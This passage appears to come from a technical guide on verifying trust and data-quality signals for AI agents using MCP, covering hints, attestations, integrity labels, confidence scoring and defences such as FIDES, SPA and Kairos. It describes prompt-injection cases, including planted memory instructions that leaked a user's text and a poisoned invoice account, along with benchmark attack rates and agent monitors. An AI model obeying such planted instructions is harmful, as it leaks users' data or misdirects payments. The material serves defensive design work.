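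SEP-1913 was still a draft in October 2026, so its details may change. Nuri found that MCP had not accepted any of the competing proposals for new hints either. gyorgy's *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer* lists SEP-1913's sensitivity values as low, medium and high. kapil8811's trial toolkit for the proposal, submitted in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, instead describes sensitivity by category, including health records, personal data, financial data and credentials.

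A company can try the draft's vocabulary now by placing it in `_meta` under its own prefix. This illustrative response comes from a price lookup on 4 December:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 17,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Product X: 49.99 USD" }
    ],
    "_meta": {
      "com.example/trust": {
        "sensitiveHint": "low",
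        "privateHint": false,
        "openWorldHint": false,
        "maliciousActivityHint": false,
        "attribution": ["price-table"]
      },
      "com.example/quality": {
        "loadId": "prices-2026-12-01",
        "loadedAt": "2026-12-01T02:10:00Z",
        "priceAboveZero": "pass",
        "currencyAllowed": "pass"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The outer structure, including the compulsory `resultType`, follows the July specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026). The price is three days old, although all five of the draft's fields look reassuring. Only the company's own `loadedAt` field shows the price's age, because SEP-1913 covers secrecy, outside influence and origin but has no field for freshness, completeness or certification. Even if MCP adopted the proposal, a company that wanted to base permission on data quality would have to define those fields itself.

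The client also has to keep the labels after the response arrives, because the agent may not ask to send the quote until several steps later. The surrounding software should store `loadId` and pass it directly to the policy engine, without relying on the model to repeat it.

### The dispute over hints from untrusted servers

A server writes its own hints, and nothing in MCP checks them. A server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only. When MCP's developers reviewed the original proposal, co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but asked what they could do with it otherwise. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a tool's display title. The developers compromised by calling all the annotations hints, requiring clients to distrust them unless they come from a trusted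 server, and letting each client decide how much weight to give them.

In a March 2026 blog post, the Model Context Protocol project said that hints can be one input to a policy engine, which might, for example, block open-world tools in any session that has read private data. The hints don't have to be perfectly reliable if the engine compares them with other signals. But they don't enforce anything, so a company that needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out needs network controls or a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the tool can reach.

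Comparing a label with other signals helps only if those signals come from a different source. A second label from the same server adds nothing, because a server that falsifies one can falsify both. Gyorgy points out that SEP-1913 would let honest servers describe more without making dishonest ones easier to detect.

Spahr-Summers's question has a better answer for hints that make a client more careful. If an unknown server marks its own result as coming from outside and the client asks for approval, a false label leads to one needless prompt, whereas a false `readOnlyHint: true` could lead to the company losing its files. Hosmer's stricter view still has some merit, even for titles. A person could approve a tool called "Save draft" that in fact sends the quote, although the blog post treats a false title as harmless.

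For new proposals, the post offers a test of whether a label is a hint or a contract. A hint is still useful if some servers get it wrong. A label that is useful only if it is true needs a contract, which belongs in the authorisation layer, the transport or the software that runs the tool. By this test, `maliciousActivityHint` can work as a hint, since a correct warning is useful even if other servers never send one. A rule that allows quotes only from prices less than 24 hours old depends on `loadedAt` being true. MCP can carry the load time, but the company has to verify it by other means, such as checking a signature or the loading job's record directly.

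### Data that arrives without a label

Much of a company's data will have no label at first. A label may also be missing because the server is too old to send one or because software along the way removed it. GitHub's file tool omits the label if it cannot tell whether a repository is public, because a wrong guess of "public" could expose private files. Without a label, the client has to refuse the data, treat it as the least trusted kind or ask a person.

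Refusing to act on unlabelled data is the safest choice, but it can block many quotes. If each quote draws on three sources, and each source independently has a 10% chance of arriving unlabelled, about 27% of quotes would involve at least one unlabelled source. An agent that sends 1,000 quotes a day would lose about 271 of them. Asking a person to review each of those would take about four and a half hours a day at one minute each, and the reviewer would often have no more information than the software.

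Treating unlabelled data as the lowest level is usually the better default. The agent can still read it, summarise it and draft a quote, but can't send a quote that depends on it. The company has to choose the cautious value separately for each kind of signal: untrusted for integrity, most restricted for secrecy and unknown for age.

Microsoft's framework, FIDES, treats unlabelled tool output as untrusted and public by default. Omitting a label therefore leads to a refusal only where integrity is concerned, although Microsoft describes the default as failing closed. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads a file of passwords, the framework treats the passwords as public, and a rule against posting private data won't block them. A company with secrets to protect should change this default, which is adjustable.

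Having the agent ask a person about unlabelled data makes sense when such data is rare and the person can find out more, for instance by phoning the supplier. Having the agent refuse is better for actions that nobody can undo, such as a large payment. Whichever default a company picks, the agent should never have more permission to act on unlabelled data than on data with the worst label, or an attacker could gain access by deleting the label.

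## Verifying a signal before relying on it

An attacker who gains nothing by deleting a label may write a false one instead, and a faulty loading job can write one by accident. Suppose the pricing agent receives a price of $49.99 for Product X, labelled as loaded at 02:10 this morning. Before a policy engine uses that load time, the company's software should establish who recorded it, whether it belongs to this price and whether other evidence supports it.

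### Hashes, signatures and attestations

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns data of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint, and changing one digit of a price produces a completely different value. Both parties must hash exactly the same bytes. Sharif gives the example of the number 1.0, which JavaScript normally writes as 1 and Python as 1.0, so the same record can have two hashes. A company that hashes records needs a fixed way of writing them, or an unchanged price of $60.00 may fail the check.

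A digital signature uses a pair of linked keys. The issuer signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key produced this signature for exactly these bytes. A certificate connects the public key to a name, and a certificate authority vouches for the connection.

An attestation is a signed statement by an issuer about a specific piece of data or software. For the price table, the loading job could sign a statement that load `prices-2026-12-04` finished at 02:10 with 1,000 rows, and include the hash of those rows.

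### Six checks in order

The agent's software can verify that attestation as follows:

1. Identify the issuer. Look up the key in a list that the company keeps, and refuse any key that is not on it. Never accept a new key just because it arrived with the data.
2. Check that this issuer may make this kind of statement. The loading job may state when it ran, but it may not certify the prices for use in quotes.
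3. Check the signature with the issuer's public key.
4. Hash the data that the agent actually read and compare the result with the hash in the statement.
5. Check age and revocation: whether the load is recent enough for a quote, whether the key has expired, and whether anyone has withdrawn the key or the statement.
6. Recompute whatever the software can work out for itself, such as the age of the load or whether the price falls within its normal range.

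If any check fails, the software should treat the price as unlabelled. It should also alert somebody if the signature or hash is wrong. Ordinary software often drops labels, but a wrong hash means that something has changed the data since the issuer signed it.

Companies can easily forget to check whether a signal's issuer has the authority to issue it. Without that check, any valid key could be used to certify anything, so a marketing tool could certify the price table. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a system for vetting MCP servers that records which sensitivity levels each key is approved for. If a key approved only for internal data is used to sign a statement about a server for restricted data, the system rejects the statement before checking the signature.

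A hash of the whole table is not much use to an agent that reads one row, so the loading job can build a hash tree instead. It hashes each of the 1,000 rows, then hashes those values in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value remains, which it signs. To prove that the row for Product X belongs to the load, the server sends the row with ten other hashes, which total 320 bytes. The agent's software can then recompute the signed value without seeing the other 999 rows.

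A statement can be genuine and recent but no longer current. If the job loads prices at 02:10 and a manager orders a corrected load at 09:00, a cached price from the first load still passes a 24-hour limit at 10:00. To catch this, the software has to look up the identifier of the latest load.

Auditors later need evidence of when the issuer signed. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA (2025), which develops signed records for media files, recommends time-stamps from an independent authority. These show that a file and its signed record existed at a given moment. Without a time-stamp, the record stops being valid when the signing certificate expires. If a key is stolen, the company can also keep trusting statements time-stamped before the theft.

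Recomputing a signal helps only if the software uses different evidence. Subtracting `loadedAt` from the current time checks the arithmetic, but if a stalled job still writes a new time every morning, old prices will appear fresh. A better check is to compare some prices with those in the system where managers set them. A random sample of 20 would almost certainly reveal a load in which 300 of 1,000 prices were old. If only ten were old, the sample would miss all of them about 82% of the time, so for a large quote it is worth looking up the specific price in that system.

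### Formats for signed provenance

In-toto and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) come from software security, where users want to know how a program was built before they install it. The in-toto *Statement layer specification* defines a statement with a subject, which names the files and gives their hashes, and a predicate, which contains the claim about them. A separate field identifies the type of claim. SLSA is a framework that supplies a predicate for software builds. This predicate records which system built the program, from which source code and with which settings.

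SLSA's *Build* guidance on verification follows much the same order as the six checks. The user's software checks the signature against keys it already trusts, compares the hash with the file and confirms the type of claim. It then looks up the build system's security level in its own list and assumes level 1 if it finds no entry, so a build system can't raise its level by claiming a higher one.

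SLSA's *Software attestations* advises people to invent a new predicate if none fits, so a company could define one for table loads. This illustrative statement omits the field for the format's version and shortens the hash:

```json
{
  "subject": [
    {
      "name": "prices-2026-12-04",
      "digest": { "sha256": "9f2c...41be" }
    }
  ],
  "predicateType": "urn:example:table-load:v1",
  "predicate": {
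    "completedAt": "2026-12-04T02:10:00Z",
    "rowCount": 1000,
    "priceAboveZero": "pass",
    "currencyAllowed": "pass"
  }
}
```

The loading job's signature goes in an envelope around the statement. An agent that uses a total from six tables might have to check dozens of such statements. SLSA (2026) describes how a trusted verifier can check them all and sign a single summary. This saves work, but a mistake by the verifier then affects every agent that relies on the summary.

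C2PA's format, Content Credentials, usually embeds the record in the file. Under the C2PA specification, the record contains statements about the file's history, a signature, and hashes that bind those statements to the content. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), version 2.4 of the specification covers PDFs and common Office files as well as images, audio and video, so a supplier could use it for a price list.

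A C2PA checking tool reports "valid" if nobody has altered the file or its record, and "trusted" if the signer is also on C2PA's trust list. That list concerns the certification of signing hardware and software and can't show whether the signer may set prices for a particular supplier, so the company still needs its own list. CAWG's *Identity Assertion*, an extension, lets a named person or organisation sign an endorsement separately from the software. The owner of a refund policy could use this to confirm the text.

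Content Credentials can disappear if someone screenshots a document or re-exports it with a tool that removes metadata. They also stop matching the content once search software splits the document into chunks. The company should therefore verify each document on arrival and store the result with every chunk. Support for the format is growing but still limited. C2PA reports that 54 products from 31 companies had passed its conformance programme by 14 May 2026.

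W3C's verifiable credentials are a more general format for signed claims about a person, organisation or thing. An issuer gives the credential to a holder, who presents it to anyone who needs to check the claim. The credential can include an expiry date and a way to find out whether the issuer has withdrawn it. The format suits a claim such as "the pricing team may certify prices for customer quotes", which the software needs to have when checking an issuer's authority, but is less suitable for nightly loads because a credential need not contain a hash of any data.

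| What the company wants to verify | Suitable format | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A pipeline run or whole table | In-toto statement with the company's own predicate | Every consumer needs software that understands the predicate |
| A single row | Hash tree, with its final value in the load's in-toto statement | The server must send extra hashes with each row |
| A PDF, Office file or image | C2PA | Exporting or splitting the file can break the link |
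| A team's or supplier's authority | Verifiable credential | Authority can change, so the software must check for withdrawal |

### What a valid signature proves

If the signature and hash are correct, someone with access to the issuer's private key signed this exact statement about this exact data. If others could use the key, that person may not have been the issuer. The signature also does not prove that the statement is true. C2PA acknowledges that its own format can show that a record is intact and comes from a recognised signer, but not that its contents are true.

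Nikon had this problem soon after an August 2025 update let its Z6 III camera sign photographs in C2PA's format. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw and got the camera to put a genuine signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates. The suspension alone did not stop cameras that already had certificates from signing more images. The revocation also had little effect at first, because the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack turned that check on, his images correctly failed. A company should therefore test its own verifier with a revoked key as well as a damaged signature. The authenticity service was still disabled in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon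 Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

Collecting better evidence when data is captured can make it more likely that a genuinely signed statement is true. Sony advertises a depth check in its *Camera Authenticity Solution* that can distinguish a real, three-dimensional subject from a flat image on a screen, although a staged scene would still pass. A warehouse could similarly require staff to scan each shelf during a stock count, which would make it harder to sign for a count that nobody carried out.

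Two attacks on software packages in 2026 caused more serious harm. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious package files under an open-source project's name, and the attack then spread to packages from other organisations. The 84 files carried valid attestations that named the correct source and build process. According to SLSA, these attestations were accurate because the attackers' code was running inside the legitimate process. On 1 June, attackers used a Red Hat employee's compromised account to bypass code review and publish at least 32 malicious packages. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found that these packages also had valid SLSA provenance.

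The incidents call for different defences. Some reports said the May packages met SLSA's build level 3, which requires a platform to isolate builds from one another and from the signing keys. The SLSA project disputes this and argues that a platform that met the requirement would have blocked the attack. The project has an interest in defending its own standard, but isolation does address the weakness the attackers used. Isolation would probably not have prevented the June attack, because an isolated build system still builds whatever source code it receives. SLSA's source track, added in version 1.2, is more relevant to that attack because it records how the code changed and whether the required reviews took place.

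A data pipeline has similar weaknesses. Someone could interfere with the loading job, or leave the job alone and change the prices before it loads them. In the May attack, the malicious packages came from runs that the build system had recorded as failures. SLSA estimates that monitoring for packages from failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. A company can likewise check for interference with little effort by refusing prices from any load that its scheduler lists as failed.

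SLSA also describes independent rebuilding, in which another party builds the same source code on its own systems and compares the results. A company could recompute a monthly revenue total on a separate system in the same way. A difference would reveal interference with the first pipeline, but if the source tables were wrong, both systems would produce the same wrong total.

### Checking the server that supplies the data

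Most data will lack attestations for some time, so the company also has to decide which servers to rely on. Sharif cites a scan of 518 production MCP servers, 41% of which had no authentication. TLS, which encrypts web traffic, can confirm that a client has reached the address it asked for, but it can't show whether the company has approved that server as a source.

Metere's proposal adds this approval. A server publishes a short signed document that gives its identity and the level of sensitivity it may handle. Before using any of the server's tools, the client confirms that:

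1. the document describes an MCP server;
2. it has a signature and names a key;
3. the client's own list includes that key;
4. the key has not expired;
5. the key may vouch for the stated level;
6. the signature is valid;
7. the level is high enough for the task;
8. the server's address is one that the document permits, if it lists any.

In strict mode, the client refuses the server at the first failure. Approving a server does not approve all its tools. The client keeps a separate list of permitted tools, so an agent allowed to search a mailbox can't call a tool that deletes it.

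Metere tested the system with a language model that produced 27,025 different unauthorised tool names and 14,378 forged documents, and the client refused them all. This was expected because the client accepts only exact names and the model had no trusted signing key, so the result mainly confirms that the code follows the design. Metere's other tests were more informative. Through them, he found that an earlier version did not properly tie a document to its server's address, which the check on permitted addresses now fixes.

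The system ships in products from Enclawed, Metere's company. According to Metere's June 2026 paper, the proposed standard had not yet been submitted to MCP's maintainers, although the acknowledgements mention a companion proposal in MCP's repository. The signed document has no expiry date of its own, and the system has no online way to revoke a compromised key. Public servers such as Google's do not publish the document, so Enclawed approves them through its own signed file.

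Sharif's MCPS draft would rank connections from L0 to L4 as well as sign messages. A server that signs its own identity stays at L0, whatever level it claims. L2 requires an identity from an authority that the client already trusts. L3 adds signed tool definitions and proof that the server controls its address, and L4 adds mutual authentication, a security audit and live revocation checks. A client can also store a hash of each tool's definition and detect later changes, which Metere's admission check does not do. Sharif's draft had no formal backing from the Internet Engineering Task Force when it appeared in March 2026, so a company should not assume that its suppliers will support it.

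Neither proposal tests whether the data is correct. Sharif points out that a malicious operator can put a valid signature on a poisoned tool, and Metere's levels concern secrecy. A server could pass every check in both schemes and still return a three-day-old price. For internal servers, organisations could get much of the benefit without waiting for a standard by combining a fixed list of approved addresses and tools with ordinary authentication.

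### Who should issue a rating

Verification can't improve a careless rating, so the company has to choose its issuers carefully. The data owner usually knows the most about the data. The pricing team may know that a price of zero marks a free sample, while an outsider would report it as a fault. But the owner also wants colleagues to use the data, and a low rating brings extra work and awkward questions. An owner's warning deserves more weight than an owner's praise, because a team has little reason to exaggerate the faults in its own data.

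An independent team has less interest in whether people use the table, but its incentives can distort ratings in either direction. If managers blame the team for every bad quote from an approved table but never for the good quotes it blocks, it will approve too few tables. If data owners pay for the reviews and can choose the reviewer, the team may approve too many. Credit-rating agencies paid by the borrowers they rate have the same conflict. Checking 400 tables four times a year, at two hours each, would also take 3,200 hours a year, or nearly two full-time jobs, and a fault could still go unnoticed for three months.

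An automatic monitor can check every load within minutes, but the people who configure it have a professional interest in the results. An owner who can raise the freshness limit from 24 hours to 72 can turn a failed check into a pass without changing the data. A vendor's default settings can also reflect what the vendor wants to sell.

A monitor that runs inside the pipeline may share the pipeline's faults. SLSA similarly distinguishes build systems that create provenance within the build's own environment from those that observe the build from outside, with keys the build can't reach. The company should run its monitor outside the pipeline, with its own key and read-only access to the data. Someone other than the owner should have to approve changes to the monitor's limits. The agent should not issue any signal that its own permission depends on, since planted text could cause it to rate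 the data as safe.

Dividing the work is probably best. For the price table, the monitor could sign the load time and check results, and the pricing team could state which uses the data is meant for. A small independent team could certify the table for quotes and set the monitor's limits. It could also compare a sample of ratings with the underlying data, which would show whether ratings were gradually rising over the years. The verifier would accept each kind of statement only from the issuer responsible for it.

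Incidents need a looser rule that lets any employee open one under their own name, because a false alarm usually only delays some quotes. Closing an incident should require the independent team's agreement. Otherwise, an owner under pressure to resume sales could simply declare the fault fixed.

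## Combining signals from several sources

A quote for a customer abroad might depend on the price of Product X, an exchange rate and the customer's discount. Each fact has its own verified signals, but the policy engine has to make one decision about the quote. Researchers have developed two ways of combining signals. One, from computer security, labels data by integrity and gives anything derived from it the lowest label among its inputs. The other, from database research, computes a numerical confidence for each item from its provenance.

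### Ordered integrity labels

The best-known label system is the Biba model, which Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation published in 1977. Every program and every file has an integrity level, and no program may change a file whose level is higher than its own. The model comes in several versions, which differ in what happens when a program reads a file below its own level:

- Strict integrity forbids the read.
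- The low-water-mark rule allows the read, but the program's level then drops to that of the file and never rises again.
- The ring rule allows the read and leaves the program's level alone, so the program has to check its own inputs.

Suppose a pricing agent's session counts as the program and a customer's email as a low-integrity file. Under strict integrity, the agent could never open the email. Under the low-water-mark rule, it could open the email but could not then send a quote until a new session restored its integrity level. The ring rule would let the agent do both, but that rule relies on the model to spot planted instructions, which language models can't do reliably.

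*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the low-water-mark idea to agents, using just two levels, trusted and untrusted. It also describes a more detailed label that lists everyone who could have written the data. If Ana and Ben can edit a price, and Ben and a supplier can edit the product's description, all three could have influenced a text based on both. Sensitivity labels combine in the opposite direction, because only people allowed to read both inputs may read the result.

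Taking the lowest label makes sense for integrity because a single planted instruction can hijack an agent, no matter how many of the other documents are clean.

### Confidence computed from provenance

Numerical confidence is meant for a different problem, in which a source is simply wrong. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2008), in *Trust Evaluation of Data Provenance*, define the trust score of an item as the probability that it is correct, and the score of a source as the expected score of its items. Each source starts with a score based on what users already know about it. The software then works as follows:

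1. **Group similar reports.** The software compares reports field by field and groups those that are nearly identical. If a group has N reports and its two most different reports are a distance φ apart, its similarity factor is `s = e^(−φ/N)`. Exact agreement gives a factor of 1.
2. **Discount shared routes.** The similarity of two routes is `(L − d) / L`, where L is the number of stops on the longer route and d is the number of changes that would turn one route into the other. Two three-stop routes that differ only in their first stop have a similarity of 0.67. If reports took similar routes, they count for less as support for one another.
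3. **Combine supporting reports.** The new score is `t = 1 − (1 − t₁s)(1 − t₂s)…`, where t₁, t₂ and so on are the current scores of the reports in the group.
4. **Allow for conflict.** The software converts each score to `τ = −ln(1 − t)`, subtracts a share of the conflicting group's τ, and converts the result back. The share grows with the distance between the groups and with the number of reports in the conflicting group.
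5. **Score derived data.** If software computes a new item from several inputs, the item's score is `(w × a + m) / 2`. Here a is the score of the party that did the computing, w is a weight for the type of operation, and m is the average score of the inputs.
6. **Update the sources.** Each source's score becomes the average score of its items, and the software repeats the calculation until the scores barely change.

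If two warehouse systems, each with a score of 0.80, report 40 units in stock by separate routes, the combined score for 40 units is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.96. If a third system with a score of 0.60 reports 55 units, and the software subtracts half of that report's τ, the combined score for 40 units falls to about 0.94.

The model can go wrong when old copies outnumber the original. Suppose three reports still show Product X at $49.99, while the system where managers set prices shows $59.99. The model counts the reports as support for one another and the correct price as a conflict. The discount for shared routes helps only if the provenance record shows that the reports are copies of the same table.

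Dai and colleagues tested only the speed of the method, on synthetic data, and left the quality of the scores to a later study. With 50,000 items, the initial comparisons took under two minutes and the scoring less than a second. Lim, Moon and Bertino (2010), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Streaming Data*, adapted the approach to sensor readings that arrive continuously. They acknowledge that the meaning of an absolute score varies with the application and the settings, although scores can still rank items within one dataset. This is a problem for confidence policies, which set a minimum score for a task, because 0.85 in one system may not mean the same as 0.85 in another.

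### Three facts and a threshold of 0.85

Suppose a company has tested its confidence scores and found that they are accurate probabilities. An agent prepares a quote using a price with a confidence of 0.95, an exchange rate with a confidence of 0.90 and a discount with a confidence of 0.80. The quote is right only if all three facts are right, and the company wants a confidence of at least 0.85 in the quote before the agent sends it.

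| Method | Result | Passes 0.85? | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.883 | Yes | The expected share of the three facts that are right |
| Minimum | 0.80 | No | The chance that all three are right if their errors overlap as much as possible |
| Product | 0.684 | No | The chance that all three are right if their errors are independent |
| One minus the sum of the error rates | 0.65 | No | The chance that all three are right if their errors never overlap |

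The error rates are 5%, 10% and 20%. If the errors never occur in the same quote, 35% of quotes contain a mistake and 65% are right. If a wrong price or exchange rate only appears alongside a wrong discount, 20% of quotes contain a mistake and 80% are right. The share of correct quotes must therefore be between 65% and 80%, so the quote should not pass.

Only the average passes, and nothing justifies using it here. If the quote also needed two more facts with a confidence of 0.99 each, the average would rise to 0.926, even though every extra fact is another chance for the quote to be wrong. An average suits a dashboard where each figure is read on its own, because it gives the expected share of figures that are right.

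Dai and colleagues' formula for derived data has the same weakness. If the software that computes the quote has a score of 0.90 and a weight of 1, the quote scores 0.892 and passes. They define trust as the probability that data is correct, but 0.892 can't be that probability if the quote needs all three facts.

The minimum gives the right answer in this example, but it can overstate confidence. Three facts with a confidence of 0.85 each would pass, yet the chance that all three are right is 0.614 if their errors are independent and could be as low as 0.55 if they are not. A company that doesn't know how the errors are related should add up the error rates. For example, it could require a confidence of 0.95 in each of three facts to ensure at least a 0.85 chance that all are right. This standard is hard to meet when an action needs many facts, since ten facts at 0.98 each guarantee only 0.80.

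### How untrusted labels spread

Both traditions require a record of which inputs produced which output. A database can often provide one, because a query names the tables and columns it uses. A language model processes all its inputs together, and nobody can yet reliably tell which of them shaped a given sentence or tool call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, calls this an open problem. For now, the only safe assumption is that every output carries the labels of every input.

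Suppose the pricing agent reads the trusted price table and then an untrusted email from a customer. Everything the model writes from then on is untrusted, including a price copied correctly from the table. If the agent saves a summary and another agent reads it, the second agent's output becomes untrusted too. The position paper calls this "label explosion", and it makes labels useless once everything has all of them. Quality signals can spread the same way. If the agent has read fifty tables and one is a year old, a cautious rule would treat every answer as a year old.

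Searching an agent's output for copied text can miss inputs that influenced it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) distinguishes explicit influence, where parts of the input appear in the output, perhaps altered, from implicit influence, where the input affects the agent's decision but none of its text appears in the output. For example, if a planted note claims that Product X is discontinued, the agent may quote a price for Product Y instead, and the quote will contain nothing from the note. The paper's labels also include a confidence score between 0 and 1, which combines the two traditions.

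Researchers can estimate an input's influence by removing it and running the model again. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) describes sampling eight answers to a question with a suggested answer in the input and eight without it. The suggestion influenced the answer in 29–33% of the validation cases, depending on the model, so a rule that always assumes influence would have been wrong in about two-thirds of them.

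The method would take 168 runs for a single decision with twenty inputs, though, if each input is tested separately with eight runs and the full set is run eight times. It can also miss a planted instruction that appears in two documents, because removing either one leaves the other in place. These estimates could help a company work out which table's age matters to an answer. They are a weaker basis for security, because an attacker can keep rewriting a text until its measured influence looks small.

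Costa and colleagues mention another approach, by Siddiqui and colleagues, which picks out the inputs that seem to matter and regenerates the answer from those alone, so the new answer needs only their labels.

### How FIDES hides untrusted text

FIDES, the planner that Costa and colleagues designed, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. A planner is the software that passes messages between the model and its tools, and this research design came before the FIDES feature in Microsoft's Agent Framework. One of the paper's examples is a request to summarise the latest three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack:

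1. The model calls `read_emails`, and the tool returns three emails with the label "untrusted".
2. The planner compares that label with the label of the conversation, which is still trusted. Since adding the emails would lower it, the planner stores them in its own memory and shows the model only a variable name, `#read_emails_0`.
3. The model calls `query_llm` with that name and an instruction to summarise. A second, isolated model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary. The planner stores it as `#query_llm_0`, also untrusted.
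4. The model calls `send_message`, with the colleague as the recipient and `#query_llm_0` as the message.
5. The planner replaces the variable name with the summary and attaches its label.
6. The policy engine checks the labels. The request and the recipient are trusted because they depend only on what the user asked for. The message is untrusted, but the rule for `send_message` can allow that.

An instruction hidden in an email could distort the summary, but it couldn't change the recipient or add another tool call, because the model that makes those choices never reads the email. A simpler planner would have put the emails into the conversation, and the same policy would have blocked the message. FIDES hides data only when adding it would lower the conversation's label, so the model can still read trusted results directly.

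This approach doesn't work for some tasks. If a user asks the agent to complete today's items from a to-do list, the model has to read the items before it can choose its tools. FIDES has an `inspect` tool that shows the model what a variable contains, but using it lowers the label of the conversation.

As a compromise, FIDES can also restrict the isolated model to a particular type of answer, such as yes or no, or one item from a fixed list. The planner records the type next to the label, and a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted free text. A yes or no has no room for a planted instruction, but it can still do damage if the question is "Has the supplier's bank confirmed the new account?" and a yes triggers a payment. A company should therefore consider what each possible answer would trigger as well as how much text it could hold.

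Variables could also help with data quality, because the quoting tool would receive the stored price and its load identifier without the model copying either.

### Memories and files that agents write

Labels are easy to lose when an agent saves something and reads it again later. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a malicious document or website planted instructions in the app's long-term memory. In later conversations, the app sent everything the user wrote to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose address contained the text. The memory was supposed to hold the user's own preferences, so the attacker's text had ended up in a trusted place.

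Girrens and Wang (2026) give a business example in *SPA*. On Monday, a user asks an agent to save the details of an invoice that lists an attacker's bank account. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. The attack needs no hidden instruction, because the agent can follow the user's request exactly and still send the money to the attacker.

The SPA system stores each result in three parts: the value, its label and a short description. On Tuesday, the model that plans the work receives the description but not the value or the label. It writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and a checker works out which labels each step would have. Retrieving the invoice also retrieves its original label, so the checker finds that an untrusted account number would reach the payment tool and rejects the plan. A summary of the invoice would have the same label. So would any step that runs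 only because of something in the invoice, which covers some of the implicit influence that text matching misses.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted attacks, and on their own version that spreads each task over several requests:

| Test | Label checks | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | Off | 0.4% | 53.0% |
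| Single request | On | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| Several requests | On | 0.2% | 35.3% |

The label checks reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half and stopped very few additional attacks, because planning before reading anything had already stopped almost all of them. The benchmark counted two of the remaining attacks as successful even though SPA had rejected the plan. The labels may still be needed, since Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack they used is a weak test of poisoned memory. When an earlier step had stored the result that a later request needed, the agent retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them.

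SPA loses some tasks because it rejects a tool call if any argument falls below the tool's required level. FIDES, by contrast, can require a trusted recipient and still accept an untrusted message. Girrens and Wang suggest setting separate requirements for each argument as one way to recover some of the lost tasks.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that works with agents whose code a company can't change. It runs the agent inside a virtual machine and records the files and network requests that cross the machine's boundary. The monitor can't detect how the agent uses what it reads, so it gives any file the agent writes the combined labels of everything the agent read beforehand. If the agent opens an untrusted web page at 09:00 and saves a price summary at 10:00, the monitor labels the summary untrusted even if the two are unrelated.

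If Kairos applied the same rule to every action, it would hold up nearly everything after the first untrusted page. For actions, it instead checks whether each value that steers them, such as a recipient or a web address, matches a value from a trusted source. If they all match and the data may go to that destination, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, unless a rule forbids the action outright, the monitor refers it to a person or a second model. The monitor can often hold the action while the agent keeps working.

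With GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of tasks when there was no attack, about the same as without the monitor. A strict version that refused every doubtful action completed only 42.7%, with about the same rate of successful attacks. The second model's judgement therefore preserved a lot of useful work with little loss of security. However, AgentDojo starts each task afresh, so these results don't show whether labels on saved files stop an attack in a later session.

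Matching values can also treat an outdated price as trusted, because Kairos adds values to its trusted list but never removes them. For example, $49.99 stays on the list after the price has risen to $59.99. Kairos can also fail to recognise a trusted value if the agent has reformatted it beyond simple changes in spacing and capital letters.

Under any of these designs, a file that agents keep reading and updating is likely to end up untrusted, so somebody needs a way to raise its label again. Security researchers call this endorsement. A person or a reliable check approves particular data for a particular purpose, which is much stricter than a catalogue user marking a table as useful. An employee might phone a supplier to check the account number on an invoice, then approve that number for this payment while the rest of the invoice stays untrusted.

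As with a cached price, a price that an agent saves in its memory should also keep its original load time and identifier.

### Separate fields for integrity and quality

Integrity and quality combine in different ways, which is a problem for any company that wants to reduce them to a single trust score. A stock count is more likely to be right if five independent records agree on it. But five web pages that agree on a supplier's bank account are all still untrusted, because one attacker could have written them all.

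A single score can also hide an attack when the data is otherwise good. Suppose an invoice is current, complete, valid and consistent, and scores 1 on each, but contains a hidden instruction, so it scores 0 for integrity. The average of the five scores is 0.8, which looks acceptable.

For the pricing agent, the software could keep these fields and combine each in its own way:

| Field | How to combine it | Result for a quote |
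|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Take the lowest label among everything that could have influenced the quote | One customer email in the model's input makes the quote untrusted |
| Sensitivity | Allow only people who may see every input | A confidential discount limits who may receive the quote |
| Age | Compare each fact with its own limit | A two-hour-old price passes a 24-hour limit, but a week-old exchange rate fails a one-day limit |
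| Quality checks | Require a pass for every fact the quote needs | A failed currency check on the price stops the quote |
| Open incidents | Collect the incidents from every fact and its lineage | A fault in the table behind the discount reaches the quote |
| Numerical confidence | Subtract the sum of the error rates from one, unless the company knows how the errors are related | 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 give at least 0.65 |

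Separate fields also make it easier to fix a refused quote. If the exchange rate is too old, the agent can fetch a new one and try again. If the customer's email has made the session untrusted, a new exchange rate won't help, and the agent needs a fresh session or a person's approval.

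## Writing the authorisation rule

The pricing agent's software can now collect verified fields about a quote and combine each in its own way. Somebody at the company still has to write the rule that turns those fields into a decision and choose the numbers in it.

### Confidence policies

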